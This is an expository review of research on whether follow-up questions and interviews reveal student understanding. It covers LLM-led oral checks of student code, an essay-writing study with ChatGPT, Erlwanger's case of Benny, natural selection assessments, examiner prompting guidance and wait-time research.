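Template questions cover only what their designers foresaw, but an LLM can read a program and ask about whatever is unusual in it. *PostCommit* (2026) describes a tool that does this to check whether students understand the concepts behind code they have submitted. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports the largest trial, in which an LLM questioned 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in spring 2026. The course allowed students to write their programs with AI.

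Each student typed answers to three questions in 16 minutes. The LLM quoted lines from the student's program and made the next question harder or easier depending on the last answer. One student had written an empty function to run when the program received a signal, and did the printing elsewhere. When the LLM asked why, the student said that this made it easier to keep track of the signals, which earned 3 out of 5. A full answer would have added that printing inside such a function is unsafe. A separate LLM call then marked the transcript without access to the program, apart from the quoted lines, and another marked the program without access to the transcript.

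Marks for explanation and for code quality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07 on the exercise that the whole class took. The explanation marks correlated with students' average grades across their degree, at 0.42, while the code quality marks did not. Automatic tests hardly distinguished between students. On one exercise, 99% of programs scored 90 or more out of 100 on the tests, while the same students' explanation marks ranged from 15 to 93.

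One would expect this if AI had made good code easy to produce and left understanding as uneven as before, but it is not proof. No human examiner marked the same students, and a marker that rewarded fluent writing would also favour students with high grades. Sarne and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by adjusting for the length of the answers, which lowered the correlation with grades from about 0.42 to 0.35. Marks on two exercises by the same student correlated at only 0.31, so one sitting is a weak basis for judging a student.

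### Can people quote their own essays?

LLMs can now write questions about essays too, but an essay can't be run, as a program can, to check the answers. The best-known study of essay writers, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), used a much simpler test. It divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with an LLM, with a search engine or with no tools. Most were students at five universities in the Boston area, according to The Decoder. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes to answer a question from the SAT, an American university entrance test, while sensors on the scalp recorded brain activity. After each session, the researchers interviewed the writers and asked them to quote from the essay they had finished minutes before.

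The LLM users were much worse at quoting from their own essays than either of the other groups, and they felt the least ownership of them. The search engine users could quote well even though they had also drawn on other people's work, perhaps because they still had to write the sentences. By the third session, the LLM users were mostly copying and pasting.

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had written without tools now used the LLM, and they remembered more of their work than the LLM users had in earlier sessions. Those who had used the LLM now wrote unaided, and their brain recordings showed weaker connections between regions than those of people who had practised without tools.

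Most of the public argument was about the brain recordings. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued for reading its results more conservatively. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deep engagement, inefficiency or overload. A commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that tiredness may explain some of the copying in the third session. Tiredness is less likely to explain the trouble with quoting, which appeared in the first session.

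The bigger limitation for assessment is that quoting tests memory for wording, and someone who forgets every sentence of an essay may still be able to defend its argument. The result is evidence that people who let an LLM write for them engage less with the text. But the researchers did not ask participants to explain an idea from the essay, apply it or answer an objection, so the study does not show how much they understood.

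### Writing it and understanding it

Follow-up questions are a poor check of whether students wrote their own programs, though one student on the Finnish course thought they "can kind of check if the student completed the task him/herself". Students were failing to explain their programs before LLMs could write them. Lehtinen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Madison and Gifford of two students who wrote original, working programs despite a basic misconception about how the programs worked.

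A teacher who treated failure to explain code as proof of cheating could accuse many honest students. Suppose that 20 students in a class of 100 hand in code they did not write, and that 16 of them fail to explain it. If the other 80 fail as often as the Finnish students did on the note exercise, another 30 will fail, so about two thirds of the 46 students who fail will have written their own code. The Finnish rate may be too high, since some of those students may have copied. But even if only 20% of the students who wrote their own code failed, they would make up half of the failures.

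A good explanation is equally weak evidence of authorship. Lehtinen and colleagues expected that students who had mastered an introductory course could answer the researchers' questions about a simple program someone else had written. A student can also have an LLM write a program and then study it until she understands every line.

Sarne and colleagues therefore scored authorship separately and kept it out of the grade. Their LLM examiner rated whether students knew details that only someone who had worked on the code would know. One student's code showed strong signs of machine authorship, with the same pattern repeated across four files, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another student could not explain the command that ended a loop, asked to change the question, and said they had not written that line. That student scored 69, and the system passed the case to staff.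 The researchers did not check the authorship ratings against records of how the students had worked, so their accuracy is unknown.

Maya's teacher could ask what happens to identical moths for evidence of whether she understands selection, whoever wrote the essay. To find evidence of whether she wrote it, the teacher would need different questions, such as which source she gave up on or what an earlier draft argued. A student who had spent a week arguing with an LLM about the essay might answer both kinds of question well, and whether that counts as writing it depends on the rules of the course.

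## Do interviews find reasoning that written answers miss?

In the early 1970s, S. H. Erlwanger, a researcher at the University of Illinois, visited a sixth-grade class to help pupils who were struggling with mathematics. One of the pupils in the class was Benny, aged twelve. His teacher thought he was one of her best pupils, and he was in a small group that had finished more units than the rest of the class. He was willing to talk, so Erlwanger asked him about his current work, and Benny said that 2/10, written as a decimal, is 1.2.

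### Benny's rules

In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) worked out how Benny got this answer. Benny added the top and bottom of the fraction to get 12, then put in a decimal point. By the same rule, 429/100 became 5.29 instead of 4.29. After Benny had turned 4/11 into 1.5, Erlwanger asked whether it would matter if the fraction were 11/4. Benny got 1.5 again, as expected from someone who adds the two numbers, and saw nothing odd about it.

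Benny also had a rule for adding decimals. He added the digits as if they were whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so .3 + .4 came to .07. This way of placing the decimal point is correct for multiplication, where .7 × .5 is .35. On a page of multiplication exercises, he would have looked as if he understood decimals.

His class's routine helped to hide this. Pupils studied alone from printed exercises, and an aide checked their tests against an answer key, with a pass mark of 80%. The work went straight back to the pupil, so his teacher heard about a difficulty only if Benny raised it. Many exercises also came with a model answer. One set, on writing mixed fractions as decimals, showed 6 24/100 as 6.24, which a pupil can imitate by copying the 6, adding a point and copying the 24. When Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern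 in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

He also drew a false conclusion about mathematics from the key. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal but that the key listed only one of them as correct, so he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right too, in a different form. He thought that 2 + .3 was .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions. He agreed that finding answers was like a game and called it "a wild goose chase".

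A teacher who read Benny's wrong answers closely might have worked out his rule for fractions, just as an assessor can work out a child's faulty borrowing from 824 − 157 = 747. But she probably couldn't have learned from a worksheet why he still trusted his rules when his answers didn't match the answer key.

Erlwanger then taught Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, so a short test on converting fractions would have suggested that he had overcome his earlier errors. But he still said that .3 + .4 was .07 and that 3/10 + 4/10 was .7. When Erlwanger put the two sums side by side, Benny defended both answers because only one of the sums had decimals in it.

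Benny's tests asked for very short answers. His case shows that a child can pass such tests with badly wrong ideas, but a single case can't show how common that is. Leatham (2014) records that Benny's was the original of the six cases in Erlwanger's dissertation. To find out how much interviews add in general, researchers have to assess a larger group with both interviews and written tests.

### Natural selection, tested three ways

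*Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection* (Nehm and Schonfeld, 2008) did this with the topic of Maya's essay. At a large university in the north-eastern United States, 100 biology students took two written tests after studying evolution. One had 20 multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options came from misconceptions that earlier researchers had documented. The other had five open questions, on topics such as why some bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics and how blind cave salamanders evolved from sighted ancestors.

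Eighteen of the students also volunteered for an interview, which covered four questions and lasted about 25 minutes on average. Markers counted each student's misconceptions and how many of seven central ideas, such as inherited variation, the student used. They also gave each interview an overall score of −1 if the student's picture of natural selection seemed faulty, 0 if it seemed unclear and 1 if it seemed accurate. Two people scored ten of the interviews separately, and their scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96.

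In one transcript, the interviewer asked a student, R, why the insecticide DDT no longer kills many mosquitoes. R said the mosquitoes' immune systems had been too weak at first, but the mosquitoes had developed resistance and passed it on, and it grew stronger with each generation. When the interviewer followed up by asking how that would happen, R described a man on television who had injected himself with small doses of snake venom until a bite no longer harmed him. The interviewer then asked whether the man's children would be resistant too, and R thought they would be, a little.

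The interviewer then asked whether the surviving mosquitoes had been different before DDT was invented, or had become different when exposed to it. Like the question about Maya's identical moths, this tests whether the student knows that the variation has to be there first. R talked about the cockroaches in his house, some of which had perhaps not had enough of the bait. He scored −1. But his first answer already contained the misconception that animals pass on resistance they acquire during their lives, which a marker could have spotted in a written answer. The later questions mostly showed how firmly he held it.

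The follow-up questions made more of a difference for a student identified as Q. He first said that vulnerable mosquitoes had died and resistant ones had survived and replaced them, which is right but doesn't explain where the resistance came from. When the interviewer asked what the resistance was, he said that mosquitoes produce thousands of larvae and so have a wide "genetic pool". He named cross-breeding when asked why. These answers earned him credit for an idea missing from his first answer.

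Something similar may have happened across the group, since 94% of interviewees used the idea that variation is inherited, compared with 71% of students on the open written test. The difference is encouraging for questioning, but the interviewees were volunteers who had scored above average on the written test (80 against 74 out of 100).

### Which misconceptions each test found

The markers used a list of 31 misconceptions. The multiple-choice test revealed 23 of them, the open written test 16 and the interviews 8. All eight from the interviews had also appeared in the open written test. The table shows the most common misconceptions as a share of all those that each method recorded.

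| Misconception | Multiple choice | Open writing | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring do not inherit a trait that is no longer useful | 3% | 31% | 21% |
| Offspring inherit traits that parents acquire during their lives | 1% | 16% | 21% |
| Sharper hearing or smell explains the loss of sight | no such option | 10% | 21% |
| Organisms become new species because they want or need to | 13% | 13% | 11% |
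| Mutations happen because an organism wants or needs them | 9% | 1% | 0% |

The open test and the interviews gave similar results, but the multiple-choice test gave different ones. Nehm and Schonfeld concluded that the two written tests together could replace interviews, with the multiple-choice test measuring what students knew and the open test measuring what they misunderstood.

The mix of misconceptions that a multiple-choice test records depends on which wrong options its designers offered and how often. The interviews and the open test also agreed partly because their questions were similar. Both included the question about the blind salamanders, in the same words. The interview question about mosquitoes closely resembled the written one about bacteria, and the one about how seals evolved to hold their breath resembled a written one about how cheetahs evolved to run fast. The topic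 mattered, since two-thirds of students used a misconception when they wrote about the salamanders, against about a quarter when they wrote about the bacteria. Interviews and essays about salamanders were therefore likely to turn up the same errors.

The comparison of 8 kinds with 16 is also unfair to the interviews, because 100 people will produce a wider range of errors than 18. The two methods found similar numbers of misconceptions per person, about 2.1 for each interviewee and an average of 1.9 for each student on the open test. More importantly, a teacher wants to know whether interviewing a student would uncover something that the same student's writing missed, and a list of errors found across a group doesn't show that.

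Interview scores correlated at 0.74 with the open test and at 0.68 with the multiple-choice test. With only 18 students, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9 and the second from about 0.3 to 0.9, so we can't tell from this study which written test correlated more strongly with the interview.

### The argument over multiple choice

In 2010, Anderson, Fisher and Smith published a defence of the multiple-choice test, which Anderson and Fisher had helped to create. According to their opponents, they argued that there was no evidence that the test exaggerated what students knew. They also criticised the salamander question for suggesting that something as complex as sight could evolve away after a short time in a cave.

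Nehm and Schonfeld (2010), in *The Future of Natural Selection Knowledge Measurement*, replied that more than 100 species of cave fish are blind or have degenerate eyes, and that such changes can take less than 10,000 years. As evidence of exaggeration, they pointed to population stability, the idea that most populations stay about the same size apart from seasonal changes. Nearly 70% of multiple-choice answers on this idea were right, but no student mentioned it in writing or in an interview.

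This is a weak example, because nobody had asked the students about population stability in the open questions or the interviews. A student may know that populations stay stable and see no need to mention it when explaining why salamanders are blind. According to a footnote to the same reply, Nehm had put the open questions to ten experts on evolution, and none of them mentioned population stability either. So leaving an idea out of an answer is very weak evidence that someone doesn't understand it.

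About 75% of multiple-choice answers on the idea that only a fraction of each generation survives were correct, but only 9% of students used the idea in writing and about 29% in interviews. Some students who chose the right option probably recognised the idea but couldn't use it, and some who left it out of their writing probably knew it. An interviewer can find out which is true of a particular student by asking. This is one of the better arguments for follow-up questions, but the study did not test it because it did not report results for individual students.

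Nehm and Schonfeld argued that multiple-choice questions make students choose between a scientific idea and a misconception, when many students hold both. One student wrote that the faster cheetahs had positioned their legs in a way that became a mutation over the generations, and that those able to run fast had survived. Only the second part describes natural selection. A student like this could choose the right option on one question and the wrong one on the next, and the score would not show how the student combined the two ideas. The written answer showed this without an interview.

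### A larger comparison

Beggrow, Ha and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Scientific Practices Using Machine-Learning Methods*, repeated the comparison by giving each of 104 undergraduates an interview, an open written test on evolution and a multiple-choice test. Software scored the written explanations and identified students' scientific and mistaken ideas as accurately as human markers did. Its scores correlated with the interview measures at 0.63, compared with only 0.35 for the multiple-choice scores.

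The written explanations shared about 40% of their variation with the interviews (the square of the correlation), compared with about 12% for the multiple-choice test. The written explanations therefore captured much more of what the interviewers found, with far less effort than interviewing everyone.

Some of the remaining 60% is measurement error rather than reasoning that the written answers missed. If the interviews and the written scores each had a reliability of, say, 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between them would be 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.63 would then correspond to one of about 0.79 between the things they measure. That would leave some room for interviews to measure something that written answers don't, but less than the raw correlation suggests.

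### The interview as yardstick

Both studies judged the other measures by how well they matched the interviews. Nehm and Schonfeld called the interview the "most meaningful, detailed, and thorough analysis of student knowledge". The main evidence that the multiple-choice test worked had also been a comparison with interviews, in that case of seven students.

Treating the interview as the correct measure is reasonable, but it means that every disagreement between a written test and an interview counts against the written test. The design cannot show when an interviewer has misjudged a nervous student or been too impressed by a confident one. A researcher who wants to know whether interviews find real understanding needs a third measure that everyone accepts, such as how well students solve unfamiliar problems some months later.

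Judging tests against interviews may also favour writing over multiple choice for a reason unrelated to biology. Students who explain things well will tend to do well in both an interview and an essay, but fluency helps much less with choosing from a list. Nehm and Schonfeld checked whether general test-taking skill explained their results by giving the interviewees ten multiple-choice questions about rocks. Those scores did not correlate significantly with any of the measures of natural selection, which rules out general test-taking skill. To rule out fluency as well, they would have needed to ask the students to explain something unrelated, aloud or in writing, and see whether the same students explained it well.

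### Automated follow-ups at ETS

Another way to measure what follow-up questions add is to compare a student's first answer with everything the student says afterwards. Researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed a format that allows this, called conversation-based assessment. The student types to one or more computer characters, whose replies depend on what the student writes.

*Conversation-Based Assessment* (Jackson and Zapata-Rivera, 2015) describes a task in which students placed instruments on a simulated volcano, collected data and predicted whether it would erupt. The software recorded students' decisions but gave little information about the reasons for them. When researchers interviewed the students, simple conversations revealed a lot about the thinking behind particular decisions. The researchers then built automated conversations into the task.

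In one mathematics task, a student works on a problem with two characters, Lucas and Sarah. If the student answers wrongly, each character proposes a different answer, so that all three disagree. Before giving any feedback, the software talks with the student about the wording of the original problem to find out whether the student can't do the mathematics or didn't understand the English. A fixed question couldn't distinguish these two causes, because either could lead to the same wrong answer.

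Jackson, Castellano and Zapata-Rivera (2016) argue in *Measuring Cognitive Skills through Conversation-Based Assessment* that this format has an advantage over both essays and multiple choice, because students can answer freely and the software can follow up on what they say. However, the software has to understand them. Jackson and Zapata-Rivera acknowledged that it might not recognise a correct answer that its designers had not expected, so they kept the conversations narrow enough to score. LLMs may allow broader conversations, though *Complex Conversations* suggests that the more complex conversations they produce may be harder to score.

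Yildirim Erbasli's doctoral thesis (University of Alberta, 2022) describes conversations in which software first asks a question that could have come from an ordinary written test. The software sorts the reply as correct, incorrect or impossible to classify, then gives feedback, a hint or another question. If the student's first answer is wrong and the last one is right, it records a partly correct path. A researcher can therefore score the first answer alone, as on a written test, then score the whole exchange and see what changed.

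Jackson, Castellano and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Measurement of Cognitive Skills Through Automated Conversations*, studied automated conversations and written answers with middle-school students. Yildirim Erbasli cites the study for the point that hints and prompts can bring out knowledge that students left out of their first answer. This fits the interview with Q, who knew about genetic variation but mentioned it only when asked.

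The longer answers that follow-ups draw out are better evidence only if they move students' scores closer to what the students know. If follow-ups raised every score by the same amount, the teacher would know no more about who understood the subject. A hint can also supply the missing idea, and an interview can change what a student thinks, so the last answer may reflect a slightly different understanding from the first.

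### The same time spent on more questions

Interviews may reveal more than written answers simply because they take longer. Nehm and Schonfeld designed the open test to take 25 minutes or less, and the interview added about 25 more. Almost any extra 25 minutes of assessment would have told them something new about the students. To show that the follow-up questions themselves helped, a researcher needs a comparison group that spends the same extra time on more fixed questions. Nehm and Schonfeld had no such group, and most comparisons of interviews with written tests lack one.

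Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Take a multiple-choice test that correlates at 0.60 with an outside measure of understanding, a made-up figure. The teacher adds a second assessment of equal quality and averages the two. The correlation of the average with the outside measure is then

0.60 × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the two assessments. The less they overlap, the more the second one adds.

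The multiple-choice test of natural selection had an estimated reliability of 0.78, so a second test of the same kind should correlate with the first at about 0.78. Adding it would raise 0.60 to about 0.64. The gain from adding an interview instead would depend on how strongly interview scores correlate with multiple-choice scores. With Nehm and Schonfeld's correlation of 0.68, the figure would rise to about 0.65, hardly better than with a second multiple-choice test. With the correlation of 0.35 that Beggrow and colleagues found, it would rise to about 0.73.

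All of this assumes that the interview is as accurate as the test, and nobody can check that without an outside measure. A proper experiment would randomly assign students to an interview or to extra fixed questions that take the same amount of time, then compare how well each group's results predicted the outside measure, taken later.

The extra fixed questions might do well, because the number of misconceptions students showed when defining natural selection had almost no relation to the number they showed in their other four answers. A student who answered well about bacteria could make serious mistakes about salamanders. With twenty-five more minutes of writing, a teacher could cover several new cases, while an interviewer who spent that time pursuing R's ideas about snake venom would cover fewer. For ranking a class, covering more cases is probably more useful than exploring one in depth.

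The fixed questions have a different weakness, in that someone has to think of them beforehand. Before Erlwanger spoke to Benny, nobody would have thought of asking a good pupil to convert both 4/11 and 11/4. Now that his rule is known, a teacher could ask a whole year group both questions in two minutes. Interviews can reveal errors that nobody expected, and teachers can then use written tests to check for them in large numbers of students. Open writing can also reveal unexpected errors. Students' essays on the blind salamanders revealed the belief that other senses improve to make up for lost sight, which earlier researchers had not documented and the multiple-choice test could not record.

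Staff time is harder to equalise than student time. For 100 students, the multiple-choice test took about an hour to score and analyse. The open test took more than 20 hours and two trained markers, though software like that used by Beggrow and colleagues would now reduce this work. Interviewing all 100 at the same average length would have taken about 41 hours, not including scoring the transcripts. A teacher with a few hours would probably do better to set everyone an open question about an unfamiliar case and interview only the students whose answers she can't interpret. Maya would be one of them if she wrote that the pale moths would stay pale "because there is no variation".

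## What makes a follow-up question informative?

Suppose Maya writes, in a supervised test, that identical pale moths would stay pale "because there is no variation". A follow-up question is informative if a student who understands the phrase and a student who has only memorised it would probably answer it differently. The two students would probably give similar answers to some of the most natural follow-ups.

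### Five follow-ups to one answer

Asking for clarification is better for catching confusion than for confirming understanding. Maya's teacher might begin by asking, "What do you mean by variation?" If Maya says that variation is how a species changes to suit its surroundings, the teacher has found a misunderstanding that wasn't clear from her written answer. If Maya says that it means differences between individuals, the teacher has learned much less, because Maya may have memorised the definition. If, for example, 90% of students who understand natural selection can define variation, and 70% of those who don't can too, a good definition favours understanding by a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, while a bad one counts against it by 30 ÷ 10, or 3.

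To answer "Why would that keep them pale?", a student has to give a reason. Someone who knows only the phrase tends to repeat it in other words, such as by saying that selection can't work without variation. Someone who understands can explain that birds in the wood would go on eating moths, but the survivors would have the same genes for colour as the moths that died, so their young would be just as pale. A circular reply doesn't prove ignorance, though, because Maya may think she has already given the reason and not know how much detail her teacher wants.

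The teacher could also change the case and ask for a prediction. If the moths were still genetically identical, but some were darker because they had eaten different leaves as caterpillars, would the population get darker over the generations? A student relying on the phrase will probably say yes, since the moths now vary. A student who understands will say that birds would eat more of the pale moths, but that the dark survivors would pass on the same genes as any other moth, so their young's colour would depend on what the young ate. Like the balance-beam problem with equal weights, this question is informative because the cruder way of thinking leads to a different answer than understanding does.

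A counterexample tests whether Maya can defend her claim. A biologist can grow millions of bacteria from a single cell, add an antibiotic and find that a few survive and multiply. Doesn't that show that a population can change without variation? A student who knows only the phrase can repeat it or give it up, but one who understands it will reply that bacteria mutate as they divide, so they were no longer identical when the biologist added the antibiotic. She might then improve her own answer by adding that the moths would stay pale only until a mutation produced a dark one.

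Finally, the teacher could ask Maya to link two ideas by explaining how her essay and her test answer can both be true. She wrote in her essay that birds made the population darker, but her test answer implies that birds would make no difference. Birds only change how common each inherited colour is, so they have no effect on colour if every moth inherits the same one. Maya can't answer by reciting the essay or the phrase, because neither explains how the two ideas fit together.

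The order of the questions also matters. The question about leaves hints that inheritance is important, and the one about bacteria may remind Maya of mutation. If the teacher asks for a definition and a reason first, Maya's answers will show what she thought before she heard either hint.

The University of Sydney's *Tell me what you learned* describes a human resources course there in which each student talks for five minutes and then answers two or three questions. At least one asks the student to explain a point they made, and another asks about a related idea they didn't mention, so students can't prepare by learning only the points they plan to make.

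### Which follow-ups drew out complete explanations

*Teacher Questioning to Elicit Students' Mathematical Thinking in Elementary School Classrooms* (Franke, Webb and colleagues, 2009) compared the follow-ups that teachers used in ordinary lessons. The researchers recorded two second-grade classes and one third-grade class in a low-scoring school district in Southern California, each twice within a week. All three teachers had spent more than a year in training on how children reason about algebra. The pupils worked on number sentences such as 100 + □ = 100 + 50, and the researchers analysed 66 exchanges in which a teacher discussed a solution with one pupil in front of the class.

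Pupils added to their explanations in 36 of the 50 exchanges where the teacher followed up, and in none of the 16 where the teacher did not. The type of follow-up also mattered.

| Teacher's follow-up | Pupil added to the explanation | Pupil went from a faulty explanation to a complete, correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Series of questions about something the pupil said | 14 of 14 | 6 of 9 |
| Specific question about something the pupil said | 12 of 18 | 1 of 9 |
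| General request, such as "Can you say it one more time?" | 8 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Leading question | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Two further exchanges fitted none of these types.

Diego's case shows why a series of questions may be necessary. He put 15 in the box in 10 + 10 − 10 = 5 + □, where the correct answer is 5. His teacher first thought he had added two tens to make 20 and left out the third. After several more questions, the teacher learned that he had added all three tens to make 30 and then taken 10 away. Both methods give 20 on the left and so 15 in the box, but they are different mistakes.

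The teacher needed only one question to find out how Lizeth had reached the correct answer to 50 + 500 − 500 = □. Lizeth had drawn lines between matching numbers, and when the teacher asked what they meant, she explained that there were two 500s, so there had to be two 50s. She was pairing numbers and ignoring the minus sign. If the teacher had changed the minus to a plus, Lizeth would presumably have written 50 again instead of 1,050.

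The teachers questioned correct explanations about as often as faulty ones (18 of 27 correct and 32 of 39 faulty, a difference that could be due to chance). If teachers ask only about wrong answers, pupils soon learn that a question means they have made a mistake.

The numbers in the table are small, and the teachers chose whom to press and for how long. A series of questions also gives a pupil more time and more chances to get the explanation right. Some of the improvement came from teaching. Diego's teacher kept drawing attention to the minus sign until he could explain the problem correctly, so his final explanation is poor evidence of what he understood at the start. His earlier replies are better evidence, and the middle column of the table is more useful for assessment.

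### What an examiner may say

A teacher can press one pupil harder than another in a lesson, but an examiner who awards marks has to give every candidate a similar chance. When the Australian research institute ACER worked with colleges that train medical specialists, it found considerable uncertainty among examiners about what they were allowed to ask (*Improving oral assessment implementation*). *Prompting Candidates in Oral Assessment Contexts* (Pearce and Chiavaroli, 2020) therefore arranges examiners' prompts on a scale from the most neutral to the most intrusive.

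| Prompt | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the task | Reading out a scripted question | Give it to every candidate |
| Repeating information | "Remember that this is an 80-year-old" | Often useful, if the examiner shows no disapproval |
| Clarifying | "What do you mean by 'X'?" | Suits most oral assessments |
| Probing | "Under what circumstances would that be appropriate?" | Depends on the purpose of the assessment |
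| Leading | "You mean type II, don't you?" | Avoid in most high-stakes examinations |

Examiners can easily cross these boundaries by accident. "Can you be more specific?" is a request for clarification, but "What type exactly?" may signal that the candidate's answer was wrong, and candidates in important examinations listen closely for such signals. Pearce and Chiavaroli also group very vague prompts such as "What else?" with leading questions, because the candidate has to guess what the examiner wants. They object to leading questions even when every candidate gets the same ones, because the examiner still shares responsibility for the performance.

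Probing is harder to standardise because each question depends on what the candidate has just said. Pearce and Chiavaroli recommend keeping the manner and depth of probing equivalent across candidates, without requiring the same questions. They warn that examiners tend to steer towards their own "hobby horses", which would be unfair to a candidate who had prepared the rest of the syllabus. Queen Mary University of London passes their advice on to its staff and also suggests preparing follow-up questions in advance.

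ACER notes that organizers of a high-stakes examination may forbid anything beyond repeating and clarifying. That would make the examination more uniform but remove most of its value as a test of understanding. Of the five questions for Maya, only the request for a definition is a clarifying prompt, and it is the easiest to answer from memory. The other four are probes, and a careless examiner can turn any of them into a leading question. For example, if the examiner asks the question about bacteria as "Don't bacteria mutate?", it gives Maya the idea she was supposed to supply herself.

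Pearce and Chiavaroli want examiners to keep a "poker face", without saying "Good job" or rolling their eyes. But Charles Sturt University's *Supporting markers in handling common assessment problems* describes encouraging students as integral to the format. An examiner can probably do both by being equally friendly after good and bad answers.

In a 1999 school geography oral described in *Assessing thinking and understanding*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, the teachers examining could ask extra questions to help candidates achieve something positive, but they had no agreed rules for doing so. Some repeated the question or asked for more information, while others broke it into simpler parts or supplied facts. Many guided candidates who answered wrongly or said nothing, but not all did, so a candidate's performance depended partly on who was asking.

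### Open questions and options

*The Narrative Coherence of Autistic Children's Accounts of an Experienced Event* compares how many story elements children gave in reply to different forms of question when interviewed about an event. Non-autistic children gave an average of 1.20 elements per open invitation to say more, 0.68 per directive question (one that asks for a particular detail), and 0.27 per question that offered options. The averages for autistic children were 1.12, 0.59 and 0.29.

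These children were remembering an event, while Maya has to reason about one, so the figures may not apply to her. But in both settings, a question such as "Is it because of the birds or because of the genes?" supplies content that should come from the person answering.

Still, interviewers often skip the open question. *And Then He Hit Me* analyses interviews with preschool children about suspected abuse. After a child's first disclosure, 33% of the interviewers' follow-ups were directive questions, 31% offered options, and none were open invitations.

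Interviewers can also improve their questions by trying them out. Thomas, Pinilla and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Cognitive Interview Design to Uncover Children’s Spatial Reasoning*, revised their interview script over several pilot rounds with children from kindergarten to second grade. The revised questions matched the intended construct better and produced less variance unrelated to it.

### Waiting for the answer

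A good question can fail because the teacher doesn't wait long enough. Rowe (1986), in *Wait Time*, reviewed nearly twenty years of research that she began by timing pauses in recorded science lessons. Teachers typically gave a pupil a second or less to begin answering, then reacted less than a second after the pupil stopped. When teachers extended both pauses to three seconds, pupils' answers became 300% to 700% longer, and pupils supported more of their inferences with evidence. Lengthening the pauses had little effect until they averaged about 2.7 seconds.

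The pause after the answer did the most to make pupils elaborate. Pupils often stop in the middle of an explanation, and a teacher who speaks at that point may not hear the rest. If Maya says "because there is no variation" and her teacher immediately asks another question, the teacher can't tell whether Maya had finished.

Rowe asked teachers to name the five strongest and five weakest pupils in their classes. The teachers waited an average of 1.2 seconds for the strongest pupils to begin answering and slightly less than a second for the weakest. An examiner who did the same would give less time to the candidates she expected to fail.

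Teachers also cut the pause short by repeating pupils' answers aloud. When one teacher stopped doing this, a pupil explained to the class that they had been able to tell from her voice which answers she liked, and could then stop thinking. This is a good reason for teachers to keep their reactions to answers neutral.

Rowe also tested how pupils respond to an objection by giving them individual problems with laboratory apparatus and saying "I disagree" whenever they stated a relationship they had discovered. Three-quarters of the pupils from an experimental science course whose teachers used three-second pauses held out through three disagreements by going back to the apparatus and arguing from what it did. Fewer than half held out among those who took the same course with the usual short pauses. Both groups had used the same materials, so pupils may have given way as much because of what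 they were used to as because of what they understood. If Maya abandons a correct answer when her teacher brings up the bacteria, that alone is weak evidence that she doesn't understand it.

Most of this evidence comes from classrooms, where Ingram and Elliott, in *A critical analysis of the role of wait time in classroom interactions*, trace long pauses to the tight control over who may speak when. In a one-to-one examination, a candidate might take three seconds of silence as a sign that the answer was wrong. Examiners can reduce that risk by telling candidates beforehand that they will pause after every answer.

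### Do people know how they reached an answer?

Asking students for their reasons seems to assume that they can report their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered evidence that people often can't. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

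Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to schoolwork. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown did not help. Everyone in this group said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

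Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what caused their behaviour pick a cause that seems plausible rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. People's reports are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. The psychologists admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general.

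People will even explain choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, they then receive the other face as if they had chosen it, and they explain why they found it more attractive.

These findings matter most for questions about authorship. If Maya's teacher asks about her past, as in "Why did you write about moths?", she could give a fluent, sincere and wrong answer whether or not an AI system had chosen the example. If the teacher asks about the moths themselves, as in "Why would the moths stay pale?", the teacher can check her answer against biology, and a correct explanation is evidence of understanding even if Maya had never thought of it before.

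Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke while they worked on a task with people who worked in silence. Participants who simply said whatever they were thinking did about as well as those who worked in silence (the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

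A "why" question can make a student produce reasoning that she had not done before. If Maya works out the reason only after her teacher asks, she has shown that she can reason about natural selection now, but not that she did so when she wrote the essay. A teacher marking her present understanding can give full credit, but one who wants to know what reasoning went into the essay needs other evidence.

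The finding also fits a long-standing defence of verbal reports. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people who think aloud voice the information they are attending to in short-term memory. This is much easier than explaining what caused a thought. Thinking aloud usually doesn't affect performance, but Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test.

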